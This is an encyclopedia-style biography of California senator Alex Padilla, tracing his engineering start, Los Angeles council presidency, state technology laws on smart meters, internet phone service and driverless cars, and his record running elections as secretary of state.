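# Alex Padilla: from MIT engineer to US senator for California

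## From MIT to president of the Los Angeles City Council, 1990–2006

Alex Padilla (born March 22, 1973) is a Democrat and former engineer who has represented California in the US Senate since January 2021. He is the state's senior senator and the first Latino to represent it in the Senate. He studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote software for an aerospace company before entering politics. He is the only sitting senator who graduated from MIT, according to *U.S. Senator Alex Padilla ’94 discusses changing careers and federal policy* (2025), an interview in the university's student newspaper, The Tech.

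Before joining the US Senate, Padilla held three offices with quite different powers. He joined the Los Angeles City Council in 1999. The council writes the city's ordinances and approves its budget, and its members spend much of their time on streets, zoning and police stations. From 2006 to 2014 he sat in the California State Senate, the upper house of the state legislature. It makes law for the whole state, so a member's influence depends mostly on writing bills and finding votes for them. In 2015 he became California's secretary of state, a statewide elected official who oversees elections and voter registration and approves voting machines but has no vote on laws. The US Senate passes federal law, which can override state and city rules, and confirms federal judges and senior officials.

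### Pacoima, MIT and Hughes Aircraft

Padilla grew up in Pacoima, a working-class and largely Latino neighborhood in Los Angeles's San Fernando Valley. His parents had come from Mexico, and his father cooked in diners while his mother cleaned houses. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Youth, Experience Face Off in Race for 7th District* (1999) that when he traveled to games in richer neighborhoods as a high school pitcher, he noticed greener fields and newer books. An older classmate encouraged him to apply to MIT, where he earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 1994.

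Sources disagree about how long he then worked as an engineer. According to the 1999 profile, he came home, got a job at Hughes Aircraft in Canoga Park, and "quickly realized" he did not want to spend his life that way. *Coming Home*, Downing's MIT magazine profile from early 2000, also says he took the job after graduation. But MIT Technology Review's *Alumni Connection*, from 2005, says he worked at Hughes during his summers as a student and went straight from MIT into a public-affairs fellowship. A Los Angeles Times column, excerpted as Bunk's *The Rise and Stumbles of the San Fernando Valley Latino Political Machine*, says he was still at Hughes in 1995, aged 22, while he ran his first election campaign.

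These accounts can mostly be reconciled if he had a student job first and a permanent one later. Either way, his engineering career probably lasted months rather than years, since he was in politics for good by 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Meet Alex Padilla, California’s first Latino U.S. senator* describes the work as writing software for satellites, but none of these accounts names a satellite or explains what the code did. They support little more than the conclusion that Padilla had a serious technical education and a short, junior spell as an engineer.

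He left Hughes by choice. He told Downing that the pay was good and he enjoyed the work, but "39 hours a week behind a computer" did not satisfy him. He gave a similar explanation in *Alejandro Padilla*, a 1999 Los Angeles Business Journal article, recalling that he drove to work unhappy and missed the feeling he got from tutoring high school students or cleaning up graffiti.

In later interviews Padilla gives a more political reason. In November 1994, a few months after he came home, Californians voted on Proposition 187, a measure to bar unauthorized immigrants from social services, including public schools. Governor Pete Wilson, a Republican running for reelection, supported it and ran television advertisements about immigration. The measure passed, though a federal court later found it unconstitutional. Marrero's *Alex Padilla*, a profile for the broadcaster KCET, quotes him on coming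 home with a degree he regarded as partly his parents' achievement and hearing a politician blame people like them for the state's decline: "That shook me to my core." In October 1994 he marched through Los Angeles with his family and tens of thousands of others. He also came to think that too many people in neighborhoods like his had never bothered to register to vote.

None of the profiles from 1999 to 2005 cited above mentions Proposition 187. In them, Padilla talks about job satisfaction and community service. He may have chosen his emphasis to suit a local audience then, or a national one later. The two motives are compatible, and his family had a stake in the matter, since his father became a US citizen only in about 1996 and his mother in June 1999, two days after Padilla's election to the council.

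### From campaign manager to candidate

Padilla entered politics through a fellowship with the Coro Foundation, which trains people for public leadership by placing them in government offices and campaigns. Coro sent him to Art Torres, a Democrat running for state insurance commissioner. Torres asked Padilla to organize supporters in the San Fernando Valley and pointed him to Tony Cárdenas, a real estate agent there who was willing to lend his phones. Torres lost, but Padilla and Cárdenas became close friends. When Cárdenas decided to run for the State Assembly, the legislature's lower house, he made Padilla his campaign manager.

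Neither Padilla nor Tony Cárdenas had run a campaign before Cárdenas's 1996 race for the state legislature. Advisers told Padilla to get at least 100 people to the campaign's opening party, and he did it with three phone calls. He first called one of Cárdenas's brothers. Cárdenas was the youngest of 11 children, and Padilla expected the siblings, their spouses and their children to fill much of the room. The other two calls were to friends with big families. Cárdenas won and became the San Fernando Valley's first Latino state legislator.

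Over the next two years Padilla worked for US Senator Dianne Feinstein as a field representative (for about a year by one account, a "brief stint" by another) and on Cárdenas's staff. He also managed campaigns for Gil Cedillo, who won an Assembly seat in 1997, and Richard Alarcon, who won a State Senate seat by 29 votes in 1998. Cardinal Roger Mahony, the Catholic archbishop of Los Angeles, demanded an apology because an Alarcon mailer had used his picture without permission and seemed to imply his endorsement. Critics also accused the campaign of sending a racist mailer. Padilla said he had not known about either mailer until the day it went out, and Alarcon said Padilla was not responsible.

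Alarcon's win left his city council seat empty, and Padilla ran for it at 25. The seat represented the 7th District, about 230,000 people in Pacoima and the surrounding neighborhoods. Padilla's only experience in city government was serving on the Building and Safety Commission. He had just managed Alarcon's campaign, but Alarcon endorsed his main opponent, Corinne Sanchez, who had run a local social service agency for more than two decades. Alarcon said Padilla had "a lack of hands-on experience in community service."

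But he had powerful friends. Mayor Richard Riordan endorsed him, as did the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor, the umbrella group for the area's unions. Sanchez told LA Weekly that she had spent two months trying to reach Riordan, and that when they spoke by phone, he told her he would back Padilla that same morning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Padilla Triumphs Over Sanchez*, Padilla reported spending $214,200 on the June runoff to her $83,700, and the federation and the state Democratic Party independently spent nearly $100,000 more. Padilla, then 26, won with 66.8% of the vote. Sanchez called it "a victory for a well-oiled political machine." The landslide amounted to only 9,188 votes, and in a race that small, a few hundred union volunteers make a big difference.

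### Two council fights: cable lines and redevelopment

The San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Padilla Finds Success With Little Issues* lists Padilla's mistakes in his first year: he failed to get Pacoima into a federal jobs program because he did not know the rules, voted the wrong way on a planning project, and filed a financial disclosure late. His chief of staff quit after six months. He kept quiet about citywide quarrels and worked on streetlights, sidewalks and a new police station because he thought these mattered most to his district.

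Padilla chaired the council's Information Technology Committee, which put him in the middle of a lobbying fight in 1999 over what people then called open access. Most homes still reached the internet by telephone, and customers could dial up any service provider they liked. Cable lines were up to 100 times faster, but the cable company could keep other providers off them. An open-access rule would require the company to carry them. Cities thought they could impose such a rule through the franchise, the license a cable company needs to operate in a city. America Online and the phone companies wanted the rule. AT&T and the cable companies answered that competition was already pushing prices down, and that nobody would spend billions on new lines without a decent return.

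A six-month study by the city's Information Technology Agency recommended against open access for at least the next three years, and three of the agency's five board members resigned in protest. According to InternetNews' *OpenNET Lobbies For Open Access in L.A*, the report had favored open access until the mayor's office directed otherwise. Riordan sided with the cable companies, and a business group he chaired lobbied council members against the rule, according to Fusco (1999), *L.A. Mayor Leads Lobby Against Open Access*.

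Padilla at first would not say where he stood. He told the Los Angeles Business Journal that summer that he wanted "a rational, reasonable approach" but was not inclined to wait for federal regulators. In October 1999 a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Time to Learn, Time to Grow*, suggested that one test of the new councilman would come when he disagreed with the mayor and acted on it. By June 2000 he had done so. *Open Internet Access* (Steins, 2000) reported that he was recommending that the council require cable companies to open their lines.

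The recommendation stood for about two weeks. Later that June, a federal appeals court ruled in a case between AT&T and the city of Portland, Oregon, that local governments had no power to impose such a rule. The San Francisco Chronicle (2000) noted that Los Angeles had joined a brief supporting Portland. The city now put its own plan on hold. Padilla turned to persuasion instead, and in November the council passed his resolution asking the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to order open access itself. Two months later, regulators approved the merger of America Online and Time Warner on condition that the new company let rival providers use its cable lines.

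Padilla welcomed the condition and asked the FCC to extend it to every cable company. The San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Open Access Assured with AOL-Time Warner Merger* lists him among those who had pushed for it, but he was part of a national campaign that included consumer groups and large competitors such as EarthLink, and a city resolution was not binding. The episode shows more about Padilla than about broadband policy. He took his time, then opposed the mayor who had helped elect him, on a question where the city turned out to have no authority.

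He had less success with a plan closer to home, a $490 million project that the city's Community Redevelopment Agency proposed for almost 7,000 acres of the northeast Valley. Padilla defended it as a way to get better housing and jobs, but many residents and business owners hated it, and one meeting ended in a fistfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Only 27 but a City Hall Elder Statesman* reported the main charge against him, that he had tried to pack the citizens' committee overseeing the project, partly by busing in supporters to vote in its election. Victor Carreon, a furniture manufacturer in Pacoima, said it showed Padilla "was willing to do anything to have it his way." Padilla eventually shelved the plan for two years, saying he was not convinced the agency could do the job. Some opponents found a candidate to run against him in 2001, but the man decided not to run, and Padilla won reelection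 unopposed.

### Council president

John Ferraro, the council's longtime president, died in April 2001. Ruth Galanter, a member for 14 years, expected to succeed him. But term limits were forcing members out, and eight of the council's 15 seats changed hands that year. Less than a week before the vote, Padilla announced that he was also running. He won 9–5 in early July, with support from five of the six newcomers. At 28, he became the youngest president in the council's history and its first Latino president in more than a century.

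The council president has only one of 15 votes, but gains power by running the meetings and choosing who sits on each committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Padilla Takes On Galanter to Head Council* explained that those assignments can determine which issues get priority. The chair of the budget committee has influence over everything the city pays for, while a member of a minor committee has little influence. The city charter also makes the president acting mayor when the mayor is away, but any eight council members can remove the president from the post.

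Padilla immediately mishandled his power over committee assignments. He left the council's three Black members, Mark Ridley-Thomas, Nate Holden and Jan Perry, off key committees dealing with housing, social services and economic development. All three had voted against him. After Black ministers and civic leaders publicly rebuked him at a council meeting, he gave Ridley-Thomas and Perry seats on two of the committees. Hal Bernson, a member since 1979, lost two important committee posts and said he would vote for someone better qualified if anyone had enough votes to win. Holden complained that Padilla kept skipping his turn to speak. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Council’s Old, New Guard at Loggerheads* (2001) reported that the losing side was plotting more or less openly to remove him but needed three more votes.

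The September 11 attacks came in the middle of this. Mayor James Hahn was in Washington on a lobbying trip when the attacks grounded the country's aircraft, and Padilla was acting mayor of the second-largest city in the United States for four days. The job was mostly communication. He appeared at briefings with the police chief, Bernard Parks, and went on radio and television in English and Spanish to reassure people. At one point there was a false report that a hijacked plane might be heading for Los Angeles. Coby King, a political consultant, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that Padilla had spoken "calmly and firmly" without overstepping his role. The episode was good for his reputation, though four days of briefings were little evidence of how he would have run the city. By November his colleagues were again discussing how to replace him.

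Padilla had a part in choosing William Bratton as police chief and in the negotiations over L.A. Live, a large entertainment development downtown. He also opposed the movement to make the San Fernando Valley a separate city, an awkward position for a politician from the Valley. He told the San Fernando Valley Business Journal that he approached the issue as an engineer "looking at solving problems", and argued that if the Valley wanted to leave because the city served it poorly, the city should serve it better. Voters rejected secession in 2002.

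Wendy Greuel, who had beaten Padilla's friend Cárdenas for a council seat, sought the presidency in 2003 but dropped out, and the council unanimously gave Padilla a second term. The Los Angeles Times' *City Council Gets New Committee Assignments* describes the committee changes that followed. Parks, by then a councilman and a Padilla supporter, got the budget committee. Cárdenas, now also on the council, got the committee in charge of the airport, the port and the water and power department. Greuel lost the chair of the housing committee, and one of her supporters lost his seat on the budget committee. Padilla said politics had played no role, which is hard to believe given who gained and who lost. There was no revolt this time, and Greuel said she had no complaints.

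In 2005, during his third term as president, Padilla told MIT Technology Review, "I get accused all the time of being very analytical and very methodical." That November, Eric Garcetti, one of the newcomers who had made Padilla president, gathered enough votes to remove him. The two agreed to avoid a public fight, and Garcetti took over on January 1, 2006. Padilla stayed on the council while he ran for the State Senate, and in November 2006 he won the seat that his former boss, Alarcon, was leaving.

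## Technology laws in the California State Senate, 2006–2014

Padilla won his State Senate seat in 2006 with 74.85% of the vote and won re-election in 2010 with 68.34%. The state had much more power than the city over phone companies, utilities and cars, and his committee posts let him use it. He chaired the Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee, which hears bills on those industries early, and a select committee on science, innovation and public policy. Several of his bills concerned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private power, gas and telephone companies.

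### The smart grid and the data it collects

An ordinary electric grid sends power to customers but gets little information back, so the utility has to send someone to read the meter. A smart grid carries data in both directions, so the utility can see demand hour by hour, find an outage quickly and charge more at busy times. These abilities matter more as a state adds wind and solar power, whose output changes with the weather.

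Padilla's SB 17, signed in October 2009, gave the commission until July 2010 to decide what a smart-grid plan must contain. Private utilities then had a year to submit their plans. Nobody in either house voted against the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *SB 17* (2009), lists AT&T, two big utilities and the Sierra Club among the supporters, and one opponent, Utility Services Customer Link. That group complained that the bill set a deadline for submitting plans but none for carrying them out, so companies could file their plans and then delay the work.

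The objection was a fair reading of the text, but the three largest private utilities were already installing nearly 17 million smart meters at a cost of about $4.5 billion, and the commission had opened its own smart-grid proceeding in December 2008. In Greentech Media's *Networked Grid 2011*, an executive at San Diego Gas & Electric recalled the company's reaction as "We already have a plan." SB 17 mostly added deadlines and annual reports to work that was under way. Padilla expected more from it, predicting in ACHR News' *California Is First State to Establish a Smart Grid Law* (2009) that the state could have a "21st century grid" in five to 10 years.

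His follow-up bill, SB 1476 of 2010, has had a clearer effect. Hourly meter readings can show when people are asleep, at work or on vacation. San Diego Gas & Electric let customers see their own readings online, but only if they clicked "I agree" to let Google, which ran the tool, use the data commercially. Padilla wanted customers to have a second way to see their data without giving it to anyone. He told colleagues that he did not want to end the arrangement with Google, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2010).

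The law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2010), does that. It also forbids utilities to sell customers' usage data, or to share it without consent except for listed purposes such as running the grid, energy-saving programs and disclosures that other laws require. The utilities had worried about losing the energy-saving programs, a main reason for buying the meters, so Padilla changed the bill to protect the programs. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Analysis* (2010) found no opposition. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility, was among those who supported the bill on condition that it be amended.

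SMUD went on to break the law. For more than a decade it helped police search customers' electricity use for signs of cannabis growing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented the people who sued, says the searches covered all 650,000 customers and produced more than 33,000 tips. Police requested the data by zip code, at regular intervals, on a form that SMUD had drafted with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. In January 2026 the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop giving police data this way without an ongoing investigation. The residents lost their claim under the state constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief. They won only under the section that Padilla's bill had created for public utilities.

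### Internet telephone service

Padilla's most disputed technology bill was SB 1161, from 2012. It concerned voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which breaks a call into packets of data and sends them over a broadband connection. Skype used VoIP, as did the home phone lines that Comcast and AT&T were selling as replacements for copper ones. At the end of 2010, California had about 3.5 million VoIP lines that could call ordinary phone numbers.

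The California Legislature's *SB 1161* (2012) barred the Public Utilities Commission from regulating VoIP, or any other service that runs on internet protocol, until January 1, 2020, unless federal law or a specific state statute directed it to. The ban also applied to other state agencies and local governments. The bill made exceptions for 911 service, existing rules on backup power and general consumer-protection law, among other things. Customers could still complain to the commission, but it could respond only "informally".

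The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechAmerica and TechNet, all technology business groups, sponsored the bill. AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and Microsoft supported it, as did the NAACP's California conference. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, argued that internet calling had given people cheaper service and more choice, and that leaving it unregulated would bring jobs when the state badly needed them. Supporters could also cite a 2004 FCC decision that stopped Minnesota from regulating Vonage, an internet phone company, partly so that new services would not face 50 sets of state rules. At least 24 states had already passed similar limits on regulation.

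AARP, the lobby for older Americans, opposed the bill along with the American Civil Liberties Union of California, Consumers Union and the Communications Workers of America. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) quotes AARP's main argument: "The need for consumer protections applies regardless of the technology used."

The commission's staff doubted that the bill was needed. In *SB 1161 (Padilla)*, a memo to the commissioners, Sadler (2012) wrote, "There is no current problem addressed by the bill." The commission had never regulated VoIP as a utility and had seen few complaints. Sadler also disputed that federal law had settled the matter. Vonage customers could plug in anywhere, so nobody could separate their in-state calls from the rest. But a cable company's home phone stays in the home, and the FCC had since said that states could regulate companies able to track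 where calls began and ended. The staff got some changes, including protection for the commission's power over traditional phones, but not the power to resolve VoIP customers' complaints or make providers register.

The bill passed the Assembly 63–12. All 12 votes against came from Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*, while 27 Republicans voted for it. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September 2012.

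By December 2017, California had 8.2 million VoIP lines and 5.8 million traditional ones. This does not prove the law worked, because VoIP was already growing quickly before it passed, and in the rest of the country too. But a rule meant for a young industry now covered most of the state's landlines. When a 2019 bill proposed extending the ban for another ten years, the commission's staff objected strongly. Miranda (2019), in *Assembly Bill 1366 (Gonzalez)*, warned that rules on repair times and on serving remote customers applied only to old-style phones and would disappear with them. Miranda also complained that companies had used the ban to dispute the commission's authority after wildfires.

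The extension failed, and the ban expired on schedule. In November 2024 the commission began requiring VoIP companies to register or get a license, as Inside Global Tech's *California PUC Adopts New Rules Implementing Sweeping Changes in Regulation* (2024) describes. Twelve years earlier, its staff had asked for the power to register them. The consumer groups seem to have had the better argument about home phones, and the bill's supporters the better one about apps like Skype. The bill's main fault was that it treated the two alike. The State Senate limited the damage by adding an expiry date, though the commission's staff had wanted an even earlier one.

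### Driverless cars

In early 2012, Google was already testing self-driving cars in California. The state had many rules about how to drive, but none prohibited the tests or required a human driver. Nevada had passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011 and gave Google its first testing license. Padilla introduced SB 1298 in February 2012.

Padilla's main argument was that self-driving cars could be safer because computers and sensors could detect road conditions faster than a person. Car crashes had killed 32,885 people in the United States in 2010, including more than 2,700 in California, and a federal study had found some driver error in nearly 80% of crashes. That figure doesn't show how many crashes a computer would prevent, since computers also make mistakes, and there was little evidence on this in 2012. Padilla also said the technology would create jobs.

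The first draft of Padilla's *SB 1298* (2012) gave the job of writing safety standards to the Highway Patrol. The final version gave it to the Department of Motor Vehicles and divided the work between the department and the legislature.

The California Legislature set the terms for testing self-driving cars. A test driver had to work for the manufacturer or have its approval, sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over at once. The manufacturer needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The legislature also listed what a car needed before the public could use it. It had to have an easy way to switch the system on and off, and a light to show when it was on. If the system failed, the car had to warn the person in charge and be able to stop by itself if that person did not take over. Pressing the brake or turning the wheel had to return control to the human.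 A recorder had to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any crash, and that data had to be kept for three years.

The legislature left the harder question, how to tell whether a car was safe enough, to the DMV. The department had until January 1, 2015 to write standards for testing, equipment and performance, "with or without the presence of a driver". It could limit the number of autonomous cars on the road, create new kinds of license and set rules for revoking permits. For cars with nobody inside, it had to hold public hearings on its rules and tell the legislature when a company applied. Approval could not take effect until 180 days after the application. Lawmakers who objected could use that time to pass a law, but they had no vote on the approval itself.

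This arrangement resulted from a dispute in June. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) lists Google among the supporters and two associations of carmakers among the opponents. The carmakers feared being sued if equipment that another company installed on their cars failed. Padilla replied that existing law already protected them. They wanted the bill to include this protection explicitly. The final text does not, but it defines the manufacturer of a converted car as the company that converted it.

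Privacy advocates wanted the cars to collect only the data they needed for driving. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could define what data that was and suggested that manufacturers instead tell buyers what the cars collected. Padilla agreed. The staff also thought it was too early to allow cars without drivers and proposed removing that part of the bill until there was more experience on the road. Padilla kept it but put it under the DMV's control. The June version would have let a company sell its cars after certifying that it had tested them. The staff wanted an independent body to judge the test results, and the final law gave that job to the DMV.

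The Assembly passed the bill 74–2 and the State Senate agreed to the changes 33–0, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Brown signed it at Google's headquarters. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that the law had no real privacy protections and would let Google move its cars from testing to sale without returning to the legislature, according to its statement in Digital Dealer's *Google’s Driverless Car Law Poses Threat to Californians’ Safety and Privacy* (2012).

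Consumer Watchdog was right on both points, since telling buyers what a car records does not limit what it records. But the DMV did not rush its rules. The rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and those for driverless testing and public use did not take effect until April 2018, more than three years after the legislature's deadline.

California still regulates driverless cars through this system. A company needs one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to put its cars into public use. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for rides. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco. SB 1298 left open whom to ticket when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law.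 Under a 2024 law, AB 1777, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer starting in July 2026.

### Earthquake warnings without state money

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, destructive ones. Sensors near the source can detect the first waves and alert more distant places before the strong shaking arrives. The warning may last only seconds, but that can be enough to get under a table or stop a train. California had a trial warning system by 2013. Padilla said in Techwire's *Earthquake Early Warning System Approved by Governor* that the state would get a full system eventually, and the question was whether it came "before or after the next big quake".

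Padilla's SB 135 required the state's Office of Emergency Services to develop an earthquake early warning system with the US Geological Survey and other partners, including private companies. It passed the Assembly 78–0 and became law in September 2013. But the bill did not fund the system. The office had to find federal or local money, revenue bonds or private grants, and could not use the General Fund, the main pool of state taxes. Calitics, a California political blog, called this the catch in the bill.

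Padilla's earthquake early warning bill ruled out money from the General Fund, which was a serious restriction. The legislature removed it in 2016 through another senator's bill, and the state contributed its first $10 million that budget year. That money came from the General Fund, according to Cal OES's *Earthquake Early Warning Legislative Report* (2023). The system launched publicly in 2019, along with a free phone app called MyShake, and has since warned more than a million people ahead of a single earthquake in Northern California. Padilla deserves credit for making early warning state policy. Leaving out the cost probably helped his bill pass unanimously, but it left other people to find the money.

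### A "business-friendly moderate"

Padilla's best-known laws from these years may be two that have little to do with technology. In 2008 he wrote a law requiring restaurant chains to tell customers how many calories their food contained. In 2014 he wrote California's ban on single-use plastic bags in grocery stores. Bag manufacturers forced a referendum on the ban, and voters upheld it in 2016 with 53% of the vote.

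The Wall Street Journal has described Padilla as a business-friendly moderate, and SB 1161 is the best evidence for that description. Industry groups sponsored the bill, the largest phone and cable companies supported it, and the only Assembly members who voted against it were from Padilla's own party. In 2000 he had wanted to make cable companies open their lines to competitors, but in 2012 several of those companies supported his bill. His other technology bills were less strongly pro-business. He let utilities and technology companies amend the meter-privacy bill, though it still stopped them from selling customers' data. He also welcomed private companies into the earthquake system.

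The description "business-friendly" fits Padilla less well on other issues. Bag manufacturers were unlikely to see him that way, and on driverless cars, where businesses were on both sides, he backed Google over the carmakers. He trusted companies with a new technology more than companies selling a familiar product, and he usually preferred to let the new technology go ahead and have an agency work out the details later.

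## Running California's elections as secretary of state, 2015–2021

As secretary of state, Padilla oversaw California's elections. The state's 58 counties do most of the work of an election, including mailing ballots, running voting sites, checking signatures and counting votes. The secretary of state approves voting machines, keeps the statewide voter list, writes rules for the counties and certifies the result. The office has a lot of influence over election technology but much less over what happens at polling places on election day.

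California elects its secretary of state through a top-two primary, in which all the candidates appear on one ballot and the two with the most votes advance to November, even if they share a party or one wins a majority. In June 2014 Padilla took 30.24% and Pete Peterson, a Republican who ran a public-engagement institute at Pepperdine University, took 29.68%. Leland Yee, a Democratic state senator who had quit the race after his arrest on federal corruption charges, still got 9.45%. Padilla beat Peterson in November with 53.63% of the vote, in the closest statewide race in California that year. In 2018 he won re-election with 64.45% against Mark Meuser, a Republican election lawyer whom he would face again in 2022.

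### A voter list, vote centers and new machines

The Help America Vote Act, a federal law from 2002, required every state to keep a single computerized list of its voters. California's version, VoteCal, was running years late when Padilla took over, and his office put it into full use in 2016. Other changes, including registration on election day, had been delayed until it was ready. The California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2020* (2021) still called for yearly reports on "Completion of the VoteCal database", though that may just be old wording that nobody removed.

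In the June 2018 primary, more than 118,000 names were missing from Los Angeles County's voter rolls. According to KQED's *What's Behind the DMV's Voter-Registration Snafus?*, an audit traced the problem to a formatting mismatch between state and county systems. The mismatch left birth dates blank, and the software treated those voters as under 18.

Padilla had a larger role in the Voter's Choice Act (SB 450, 2016). Two state senators carried the bill, but he sponsored it, using Colorado's system as a model. A county that adopts the law mails every registered voter a ballot and replaces neighborhood polling places with fewer vote centers. Voters can go to any center in the county, and some centers open ten days before the election. They can also mail the ballot back or leave it in a county drop box. But some people have to travel farther to vote in person.

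Counties could choose whether to join, and five did in 2018. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020), the official record of the November 2020 results, lists 14 counties as having used the system. These included Los Angeles, Orange and Santa Clara, and together the 14 had almost half of the state's registered voters.

As a state senator, Padilla helped write the voting machine rules he later applied as secretary of state. His 2013 bill, SB 360, let the secretary of state approve a voting system without waiting for federal approval and made it easier for a county to develop its own. In February 2019, he withdrew approval from older systems and told counties to replace them in time for the March 2020 primary. The counties chose the new machines, and the state helped pay for them.

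Los Angeles County built its own voting system, which Padilla approved in January 2020 with conditions. Some voters there waited for hours in the March primary, largely because the devices poll workers used to look up voters had trouble synchronizing with the voter list. Padilla urged the county to mail every voter a ballot for November.

### Automatic registration at the DMV

Automatic voter registration was the most troubled change. Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher wrote the law, AB 1461, and Governor Brown signed it in October 2015. Californians could already register at the DMV, but they had to ask. Under the new system, the DMV registers eligible customers when they apply for a license or ID card, unless they decline. The law made the DMV and Padilla's office jointly responsible for building the system.

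Automatic voter registration at the DMV started in April 2018, and over the next six months the DMV admitted to three batches of errors. In May it reported 77,000 faulty registrations, caused by software that sometimes produced two forms for one voter with different parties on them. In September it reported another 23,000, in which staff switching between computer windows had changed people's party, language or vote-by-mail choices. The October batch was the smallest but the most serious, because data-entry mistakes had led the DMV to register about 1,500 people who were not eligible to vote. Some were not citizens, while others were under 18 or on parole for a felony.

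Kathay Feng of Common Cause, a voting-rights group that had worked with the DMV on the program, told KQED that the department was "patching together an old system with several new systems". Staff had to link the records by hand until an integrated version arrived in late September.

The state hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine more than 3 million registration files from the first five months. The Los Angeles Times' *Nearly 84,000 duplicate voter records found in audit* (2019) reported 83,684 duplicate registrations and 171,145 cases in which the DMV's records showed a party preference that was missing from the data elections officials received. These figures probably overlap with the errors the DMV had already admitted, so adding them to those errors would count some twice.

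The auditors also traced the system's problems to a rushed launch and unclear responsibilities. Officials had launched it three months early to have it ready for the June primary. To make the date, they cut the testing time and ran every kind of test at once instead of in stages. Employees told the auditors that "multiple people were thought to be responsible" for certain tasks. Amy Tong, who ran the state's technology department, denied that the audit had found any actual errors and attributed the mismatches to differences between the two databases.

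Local officials said they had caught the duplicates and that nobody had been able to vote twice. Padilla's office did find six people who had registered through the new system and voted even though the state had incomplete information about their eligibility. Meuser told Stateline that he was more worried about public trust than about noncitizens voting (*Glitches in California Embolden Automatic Voter Registration Foes*, 2019). Patricia Bates, a Republican state senator, wanted the DMV to suspend the program and go back to registering only people who asked.

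Padilla blamed the DMV. When it reported the 23,000 errors, he said he was "extremely disappointed and deeply frustrated", according to CBS News. He had a point, since the DMV's staff and software caused most of the mistakes, and the auditors recommended giving his office more control over future upgrades. But the law had made him jointly responsible from the start, and the work was rushed because of an election, which was more his responsibility than the DMV's.

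The Public Policy Institute of California found that the program more than doubled the number of people registering through the DMV in its first year and raised the overall registration rate. The program did not clearly help the groups least likely to be registered, although helping them had been one of the main arguments for it.

### Refusing the Trump commission

Mike Madrid, a Republican consultant and critic of Donald Trump, complained to KQED that the DMV's mistakes had "legitimized that fear mongering" about elections. Padilla had been fighting Trump on this subject since 2017. After losing the popular vote in 2016, Trump claimed that people had cast three to five million illegal votes. In May 2017 he set up a commission on election integrity under Vice President Mike Pence, with Kris Kobach, the Kansas secretary of state, as vice chair.

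In late June Kobach wrote to every state asking for voters' names, addresses, birth dates, parties, felony convictions, voting history since 2006 and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. He said the commission would make the documents it received public. Padilla refused the next day, and the Washington Examiner's *Multiple states reject request from Trump's voter fraud commission* named him as the first official to object. The Times of San Diego's *California Balks No Data for Trump's Election Panel* (2017) reported his argument that taking part would "legitimize the false and already debunked claims" of fraud. He thought aging voting systems and Russian interference were the real threats. He later added that the commission had no authority to demand the data and that handing it over would compromise voters' privacy.

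Kobach replied that he wanted only records already publicly available, so that the commission could look for fraud. This was his best argument, because California already let campaigns and researchers obtain much of its voter file, but it was a weaker defense of asking for parts of Social Security numbers or publishing everything. In July, after a court declined to block the collection, Kobach asked again. He wrote that more than 30 states had agreed or were considering what to send, according to Talking Points Memo's *Voter Fraud Panel Makes Another Data Request, California Immediately Rejects*. Padilla told CNN (2017), "Once again, my response is no."

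Trump dissolved the commission in January 2018 without showing fraud on anything near the scale he had claimed. The dispute returned in his second term, when the Justice Department sued for California's voter list in 2025, citing civil rights and voter registration laws. Padilla's successor, Shirley Weber, offered to let officials inspect a version with some private details removed. KEYT's *Federal judge dismisses DOJ demand for Californians' private voter data* (2026) reported that the state won in the trial court that January.

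### The 2020 election

In 2020 every active registered voter in California got a ballot in the mail under an order Governor Gavin Newsom issued on May 8 because of the pandemic. Republicans sued, calling the order an unlawful power grab, and the legislature then put the requirement into law with AB 860. Counties mailed the ballots, and Padilla issued emergency rules in September on checking signatures and processing ballots. His office also offered a statewide ballot-tracking service, which more than 5 million voters signed up for.

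The Statement of Vote gives the results of all this:

| | November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Eligible to register | 25,090,517 |
| Registered | 22,047,448 (87.87% of those eligible) |
| Ballots cast | 17,785,151 |
| Turnout of registered voters | 80.67% |
| Turnout of eligible voters | 70.88% |
| Voted with a mail ballot | 15,423,301 (86.72% of ballots cast) |

Turnout among eligible voters in 2020 was the highest since 1952, up from 58.74% in 2016. Nearly all voters in Mendocino County used a mail ballot, compared with about 62% in Imperial County.

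In the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Alex Padilla Certifies Record Setting General Election Results* (2020), Padilla said the state had built on the Voter's Choice Act instead of starting from scratch. That seems fair, since several large counties had already used mailed ballots and vote centers. The effect of mailed ballots on turnout is harder to judge, because community groups told CalMatters that easier registration and strong feelings about the election also mattered, and turnout rose nationwide that year. In 2021 the legislature made mailing a ballot to every active voter permanent.

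### The Republican drop boxes

In October 2020 the California Republican Party set up its own ballot boxes at churches, gun stores and gas stations in Fresno, Los Angeles and Orange counties. Some were labeled "official". Padilla told county officials on October 11 that the boxes were illegal. The next day, he and Attorney General Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, ordered the party to remove them.

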